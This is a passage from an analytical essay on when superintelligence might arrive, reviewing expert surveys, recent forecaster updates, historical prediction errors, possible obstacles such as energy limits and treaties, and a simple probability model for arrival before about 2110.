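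Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must assume that science continues undisrupted. This standard is lower than the one for superintelligence, because the machines don't have to be far better than the best people, but it is stricter in one way, because it covers physical work such as plumbing.

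AI Impacts asks other respondents when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from the 2023 round.

| Survey | Respondents | 50 per cent chance for every task | 50 per cent chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2058 | about 2138 |
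| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions ought to get nearly the same answer. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. Yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. Perhaps "task" makes people think of separate pieces of work that a machine could learn one by one, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or teacher does. A government would have to plan for both possibilities, because researchers asked about tasks think machines will probably reach this level well before 2110, but when asked about occupations they put the chance by that year at slightly less than even.

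Surveys ask some respondents for the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a certain number of years. AI Impacts has found that the second form consistently produces later dates. Each respondent supplies only three combinations of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. The analyst's choices affect estimates for 2110 more than they affect the median, because many respondents' last answer is about a much earlier year.

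The answers are also unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which new respondents gave 2060 as the year with a 50 per cent chance. But people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. The large shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 came during the fourteen months in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the shift may be due to a change in who answered, since AI Impacts recruited from six conferences and journals in 2023 and only two in 2022.

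The median respondent to the 2022 survey also gave a 60 per cent chance that, within 30 years of being able to beat people at every task, machines would be *vastly* better than people at all professions, which is close to superintelligence. Thirty years after 2047 is 2077, well within the lifetimes of today's children and grandchildren.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and summed up their views in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the forecast was made. That growth would be rapid but wouldn't require superintelligence.

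People who take part in such surveys may be unusually interested in advanced AI. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of those invited replied to an earlier survey that Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence*, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the survey's creators had organised. AI Impacts invites a much broader group, but people still choose whether to answer.

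### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which machines take over AI research during 2027. It now publishes regular forecasts for three milestones:

- An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI.
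- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This comes close to superintelligence, which has to be *far* better.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, describe a simple way to date the first milestone. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers now (*u*), how many times faster it would make them at the milestone (*U*), and how many months *u* − 1 takes to double (*d*). If that growth continues, the remaining time is

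*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. These give about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. After considering other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Eli Lifland January 2030.

In November the group moved its dates forward sharply, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect SAR to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods to date SAR:

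| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

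The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on the same few months of data about one company. In August three methods also gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but it had to revise its forecasts within three months. The February 2027 date needs particular caution because it relies on the small and unusual minority of simulations that match METR's estimate. In August even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as that estimate implies. The group says it has not worked out why its model was wrong.

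Other forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

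### Reasons to expect it later

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has given some of the latest dates among well-known AI forecasters. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra each estimated how long it would be until AI could do 99 per cent of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil expected AI to need much more compute to gain the abilities it still lacked, and he thought compute could not keep growing so fast. In 2025 he shortened his estimate to about 20 years. Even his earlier 40-year median gives a date of about 2063, nearly half a century before the end of the window.

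Tadepalli focuses on the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats TED-AI as one more milestone that automated researchers will reach, so faster AI research brings its date forward. Tadepalli replies that people who expect slower progress usually reject this assumption, because automated researchers might still lack data from other fields. He thinks such a shortage is plausible but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

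This is a good reason to doubt that TED-AI will follow SAR within months, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive by 2110. If the missing data are records of how operations and negotiations turn out, people and machines can spend decades collecting them. Tadepalli's objection would undermine the longer forecast only if some important skills could not be learned from any amount of such data.

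El Louadi (2025) argues more broadly in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's essay, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, and human researchers still invent every major new design. He also points out that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

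The fall in MMLU gains shows little, because no model can score more than 100 per cent and the best were already near the top. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weak evidence, because for most of that time no machine could do useful AI research. The better test began only when companies gave much of that research to AI, and METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic. El Louadi's point about new designs is stronger, because AI has yet to invent anything as important to the field as the transformer.

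Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread through the economy over decades, though they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Even if they are right about how slowly businesses adopt AI, slow adoption would not prevent a laboratory from building a superintelligence. It would delay the effects on people.

### Forecasts that came too early

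The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists some of the field's best-known mistakes:

- In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39.
- In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years.
- In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation.
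- In 1988 Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010.

The catalogue is a useful warning, but it can't show how often AI forecasts fail, because it leaves out forecasts that came true and predictions that machines would *not* do something they now do easily.

Some forecasters assume that a quantity that has grown steadily will continue to do so, and that everything else will follow. Fisher and Severini trace this mistake back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal production kept doubling, proposed a general "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has used a similar method with computer chips to predict a singularity in the mid-2040s.

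Forecasts that assume growth will level off can also fail. Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's main critics, thinks that growth normally follows an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and estimated that it would stabilise at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. S-curves fit many completed trends well, but the early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so early data often can't show where growth will flatten.

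Forecasters now project over much shorter periods than Adams did. Extending a trend in AI research by one year is much safer than extending coal production by a century. But the AI trend is in performance on particular tests, and a forecaster still has to assume that improving on them leads to superintelligence.

### Forecasts that came too late

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including ones he got wrong himself, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

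| Event or measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
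| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast is the most striking because AI researchers themselves expected to wait almost 30 years for something that took less than two. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came closer, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

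Forecasters have not always underestimated progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7. They were clearly wrong only on a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

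Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than forecasts about mathematics. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. So people have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with clear answers, but not how fast it would change everyday work, and a forecast of superintelligence depends on both kinds of task.

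### How much weight the dates deserve

A precise date deserves little weight. Between February and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from 2029 to November 2027, and the whole group then changed its forecast for SAR because of one report. It is reasonable to revise forecasts often when new evidence arrives, but such frequent changes also show how little evidence supports any particular year.

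The same forecasts are more useful for judging a period of 84 years. If today's forecasters are as wrong as Simon and Newell were about chess, one of the most famous errors in the field's history, everything will take 3.9 times as long as they expect. The superintelligence Patel forecasts by 2030 would then arrive by about 2042. Erdil's 2025 estimate of 20 years would become 78, ending in 2103. The 2023 survey's date for machines that beat people at every task would move from 2047 to about 2117, just outside the window, and it would take an error about this large to push that date past 2110.

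This check assumes that forecasters are right about what will happen and wrong only about when. That was true of Simon and Newell but not of Adams, because progress was never going to become infinite. If AI reaches a ceiling below the level of the best people in many kinds of work, multiplying the waiting time will give the wrong answer.

The AI Futures Project's formula shows why the choice between 2027 and 2040 matters little over the lifetimes of today's children and grandchildren. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2028 if *u* − 1 doubles every five months, in 2035 if it doubles every two years, and in 2069 if it doubles every ten years. These are dates for an automated coder, not forecasts of superintelligence. But even a 24-fold error in the speed of growth moves the milestone by only about four decades. A halt in the trend could delay it beyond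 those lifetimes.

The disagreement that matters is therefore about the chance that superintelligence arrives after 2110 or never. Forecasters' medians are a poor guide to this, because two people can agree on the median and still disagree about the later dates. They can also disagree about 2027 but agree about 2110. Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder had a median of January 2030, but included a 10 per cent chance of arrival after October 2070.

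Some sceptics refuse to forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini mention the philosopher Margaret Boden, who doubted the value of long-term predictions about AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited one analysis of AI's economic effects to ten years. Their caution is sensible, but it doesn't favour either side. Someone who says that nobody can know what AI will do by 2110 can't also be confident that superintelligence won't exist by then. But ignorance doesn't make superintelligence a serious possibility, so the argument needs evidence that machines can surpass people and that they are improving.

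### What could prevent it

Even if superintelligence is possible and progress would otherwise be fast enough, an obstacle could keep it from arriving by 2110. The obstacle would have to last 80 years if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but only 20 if it would otherwise arrive in 2090. A shorter obstacle would delay superintelligence, but not past 2110.

Energy will probably slow the growth of compute. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast was that AI would use 7 per cent of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share in 2025. Another sevenfold rise would take it to 49 per cent, and one more after that would require more than three times the country's whole supply. The electricity industry can expand, but not sevenfold every five years. Chip production is also limited, because new factories take years to build and cost tens of billions of dollars.

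Even if total electricity were limited, AI could still improve through better chips, which do more work with the same power, and better software, which needs less work for the same result. An energy limit would defeat the argument only if these improvements also stopped almost completely for decades. The human brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level thinking does not physically require the output of a power station.

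A financial crash could have a larger effect than a shortage of electricity. El Louadi considers AI investment a speculative bubble and quotes the economist David McWilliams, who calls AI chips "digital lettuce" because they lose value so quickly. A crash would therefore be more serious for AI than it was for railways, whose tracks remained useful for decades after investors lost their money. If companies stopped buying chips, much of their computing power would be obsolete within several years. But AI investment collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each time it recovered within about a decade. AI companies also have large revenues now, so a crash would be less likely to end the work altogether.

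War could slow AI down or speed it up. The Second World War helped produce the first electronic computers, and governments that expect a war may spend more on AI. If a war destroyed the leading chip factories, rebuilding should still take years rather than generations. West Germany and Japan exceeded their prewar output within about ten years of 1945, although bombing had ruined many of their cities.

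A collapse of civilisation is different, because survivors might lose the trained people, supply chains and wealth that make advanced chips possible. Nobody has ever rebuilt an industry like this from nothing. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed a large share of humanity could plausibly delay superintelligence beyond 2110, but only the most extreme collapses would last that long.

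People could also decide not to build superintelligence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd" once one understands the stakes. But each company fears that if it stops alone, its rivals will continue. Vinge expected this kind of competition in 1993, and Fisher and Severini add that believing advanced AI is inevitable intensifies the competition.

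So far, companies have slowed down only briefly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in its response that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. A delay this short may give engineers time to improve security, but it doesn't change a forecast for 2110.

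Governments could require longer pauses. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. Such a law would bind only companies under US jurisdiction, and a later Congress could repeal it. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement by researchers at leading AI companies that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

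Most detailed proposals are for a delay rather than a permanent ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Even if the plan worked perfectly, 70 years of the window would remain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous progress until developers could continue safely. The United States and China would lead it, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips.

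A treaty would have to restrict research as well as large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that software efficiency triples each year. If that continued and governments only capped the compute used to train a model, developers could get a thousand times as much from the same compute after about six years. If efficiency gains slowed to 10 per cent a year, that would take more than 70 years. Scher and colleagues therefore want limits on dangerous research too, but inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a small group of researchers working on better algorithms.

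International bans can last a long time. The Antarctic Treaty has kept military bases off Antarctica since 1961, but no country had much to gain by breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years with an enormous weapons programme. Building superintelligence would offer a larger reward than breaking either treaty, and more efficient software would make cheating easier over time. A ban that lasted from 2030 to 2080 would survive about as long as the convention has so far, but would still leave 30 years before 2110 in which someone could build a superintelligence.

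## Combining the steps into a probability

Anyone who has judged the steps separately can combine the judgements into one estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives before about 2110. The calculation needs five probabilities, and the last three all assume that steps one and two are true:

- *p₁*: step one is true.
- *p₂*: step two is true, if step one is.
- *a*: AI research done by AI accelerates.
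- *f*: superintelligence arrives by 2110, if research accelerates.
- *s*: superintelligence arrives by 2110, if research does not accelerate.

The chance of superintelligence in the window is then

*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × [*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *s*].

The formula multiplies the probabilities of steps one and two because the conclusion needs both. It omits step three because the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Step four splits the future into two routes, and the formula adds their probabilities because superintelligence could arrive by either.

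Acceleration here means a self-sustaining intelligence explosion. A milder speed-up, like the one at Anthropic, belongs to the other route and is a reason to raise *s*. The figures for *f* and *s* should also allow for war, a lasting ban and other defeaters, so subtracting for those again at the end would count them twice.

### Two imaginary readers

Both of these readers are imaginary, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates. A sympathetic reader gives steps one and two 0.9 each, acceleration 0.3, arrival with acceleration 0.9 and arrival without it 0.3:

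0.9 × 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.81 × 0.48 ≈ 39 per cent.

A sceptic gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1:

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.25 × 0.17 ≈ 4 per cent.

The next table shows what happens when each reader adopts one of the other's figures and keeps the rest.

| Input | Sympathetic reader | Sceptic | Sympathetic reader's new result (was 38.9%) | Sceptic's new result (was 4.3%) |
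|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| Step two | 0.9 | 0.5 | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| Acceleration | 0.3 | 0.1 | 29.2% | 7.8% |
| Arrival with acceleration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 36.5% | 4.5% |
| Arrival without acceleration | 0.3 | 0.1 | 27.5% | 8.8% |

The sympathetic reader's result falls most if they adopt the sceptic's doubts about step one or step two. Becoming more hopeful about progress without an explosion raises the sceptic's result most, roughly doubling it.

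These differences partly reflect how far apart the two readers started. Raising each input by 0.1 in turn shows that arrival without acceleration matters most for both, adding 5.7 percentage points to the sympathetic reader's result and 2.3 to the sceptic's. Both think an explosion unlikely, so their results depend mostly on the slower route. Thorstad argues that the extraordinary growth of an explosion deserves little credence until there is extraordinary evidence for it, which supports a low figure for *a*. But even with *a* at zero, the results are 24 per cent for the sympathetic reader and 2.5 per cent for the sceptic.

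General doubt is not enough to bring the probability below 1 per cent. The sceptic would have to be at least 94 per cent sure that step one or step two is false, or keep both steps at 0.5 and lower the probabilities of acceleration and of arrival without it to 0.02 each, which gives 0.9 per cent. The second option means believing that, even if machines can surpass people, 84 years of progress without an explosion has a 98 per cent chance of falling short. A forecast that confident needs evidence of a particular obstacle.

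### How multiplication can make things look too unlikely

The simplest error is to multiply in the probabilities of steps that the conclusion doesn't need. Suppose the sympathetic reader also gives step three a probability of 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of all four steps by the chance of arrival with acceleration gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 7 per cent, instead of 39 per cent. This calculation treats human incomprehension as a requirement and leaves out the slower route.

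Another error is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose the sceptic's doubts about steps one and two both come from the worry that machines can never acquire good judgement. Each step has a probability of 0.1 if the worry is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. A sceptic who thinks the worry is as likely to be right as wrong will therefore give each step a probability of 0.5. Treating the steps as independent would give a 25 per cent chance that both are true, but the correct figure is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 41 per cent, which raises the final result from 4 to 7 per cent. Bates likewise warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain are very uncertain.

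In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). After Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

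Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and blames three mistakes. People forget to estimate each later stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded, even though those successes would be evidence about it. They overlook other ways to reach the outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. Ten stages at 80 per cent each multiply to 11 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, each of the ten stages needs a probability of about 99 per cent, which sounds overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially easy to mislead this way.

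"Fallacy" is a harsh word for a method that can work well. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the prospects for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he knew of no other route that was nearly as likely. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

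The method has produced one of the lowest published estimates for advanced AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16 to 95 per cent, and got a 0.4 per cent chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They conceded that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but replied that each of theirs assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. That assumption lowered some of the probabilities, because they thought progress towards such AI would make war and strict regulation more likely.

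A critic in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another, as much better algorithms could for mediocre chips. The critic compared the estimate to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average at 1/2⁵, or 3 per cent, as if all five had to be above average. For the symmetrical bell curves the critic had in mind, the right answer is 50 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied making this mistake.

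Whoever is right, their result is weak evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2110. Two of the ten steps, cheap robots and running costs below $25 an hour, are not necessary for superintelligence, and leaving out just those two raises the product to about 4 per cent. Their deadline of 2043 is also 67 years earlier, and they expected much higher chances after it.

### How a good story can make things look too likely

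Someone might tell a story in which a company automates its programmers one year and its researchers the next, and has a superintelligence the year after that. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. The story also contains assumptions that are easy to miss, for example that skill at AI research carries over to diplomacy and medicine.

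Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole scenario. They also think multiplying every factor together would hide the differences between routes, and they decline to give a probability of extinction.

Adding up routes carries its own risk, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Suppose there are five separate routes to some outcome, each with a true chance of 4 per cent, and an enthusiast estimates each at 14 per cent. The total comes to 70 per cent instead of 20, although no single estimate looks extreme. The formula above limits this error, because the chances of acceleration and no acceleration must add up to one. But someone can still inflate *s* by imagining many ways ordinary progress might succeed.

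### Do the numbers express anything but mood?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of arithmetic as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by reasoning from a reliable model, as astronomers do with asteroids. They call forecasts of human extinction caused by AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because neither method is available, which leaves only subjective probabilities.

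Their best evidence is how much informed people disagree. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Past accuracy can't settle such disputes either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1 per cent.

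They are writing about extinction, which is less likely than the arrival of superintelligence, but much of the criticism applies here too. There are no past superintelligences to count, and nobody can score a forecast for 2110 until then. A reader can also start from the answer that feels right and choose inputs to match. The problem with rare events applies to sceptics too, because someone who puts the chance at one in a million has no record that could show it isn't really 1 per cent.

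Some people go further and hold that a probability is valid only if similar events have happened before and the mechanism is known, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk. That standard would rule out any probability for the first use of a new technology, which governments often have to prepare for. Risk scientists use a looser standard. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they treat a subjective probability as a statement of what the assessor believes, given their knowledge. They also sometimes use intervals instead of single figures.

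Ranges show the uncertainty much more clearly than single numbers. Suppose the sympathetic reader assigns probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 to each of steps one and two, 0.1 to 0.5 to acceleration, 0.8 to 0.95 to arrival if there is acceleration, and 0.1 to 0.5 to arrival if there isn't. The combined probability then ranges from 11 to 65 per cent, so "39 per cent" looks far too precise.

Numbers can still be better than words. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus's forecasters moved from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 in late January and 70 on 11 February, so anyone following them could see how much the danger had grown. Those forecasts covered only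 the next few months, and they are no evidence that anyone can forecast 84 years ahead. For the longer question, the arithmetic is most useful for showing two people which of their disagreements matters.

### What probability is serious?

People have understood the phrase "serious possibility" to mean very different probabilities. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts used it to describe the chance of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department's planners had taken it to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

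Kent later proposed fixed meanings for such words. "Probably not" would mean a 30 per cent chance, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" a 7 per cent chance, give or take 5. On this scale, the sympathetic reader thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive by 2110, and the sceptic thinks it almost certainly won't. Both might still call it a serious possibility, because that judgement also depends on the stakes and on what planning would require.

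Space agencies have had to choose thresholds for acting on asteroid threats. *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), by SMPAG, an international group that plans space missions against asteroids, recommends a public warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The group chose 1 per cent as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. It would start planning a space mission at the same probability if the object were over 50 metres across and the impact less than 50 years away. Preparations on the ground would begin only above 10 per cent, for impacts within 20 years.

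The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids* reports that the asteroid 2024 YR4 first triggered the warning in January 2025, when its chance of impact reached 1.3 per cent. Later observations all but ruled out a collision with Earth. The warning was still reasonable, because nobody could have known that in January.

Nuclear regulators aim for much lower probabilities. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives benchmarks per reactor per year of less than one chance in 10,000 for severe core damage and less than one in a million for a large release of radioactive material. If all of the United States' reactors, about 94 in total, ran for 84 years exactly at the second benchmark, the chance of at least one large release would be about 0.8 per cent, well below the sceptic's 4 per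 cent for superintelligence.

These benchmarks are less firm than they look. The commission uses them to judge its regulations, but a plant does not have to meet them to get a licence. In 1993 the commission gave up trying to define a "large release" precisely. It is also rewriting its rules, as NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains.

Neither standard fits superintelligence well. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from measurements, and engineers can test pumps and valves, but estimates for superintelligence rest mostly on judgement. Superintelligence could also do great good, so the probability of its arrival is not the probability of a disaster, as it is for an asteroid impact or a radiation leak. Finally, a forecast of superintelligence can lead companies to race or governments to intervene, which would change the probability, whereas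 an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people believe about it.

The asteroid rules set different probability thresholds for different responses, and this is the part that transfers best to AI. Drawing up plans is cheap, so it makes sense to start at a low probability, while expensive measures need a higher one. A sceptic who puts the probability at 4 per cent could consistently support paying for inspections of AI companies while opposing a ban on their research.
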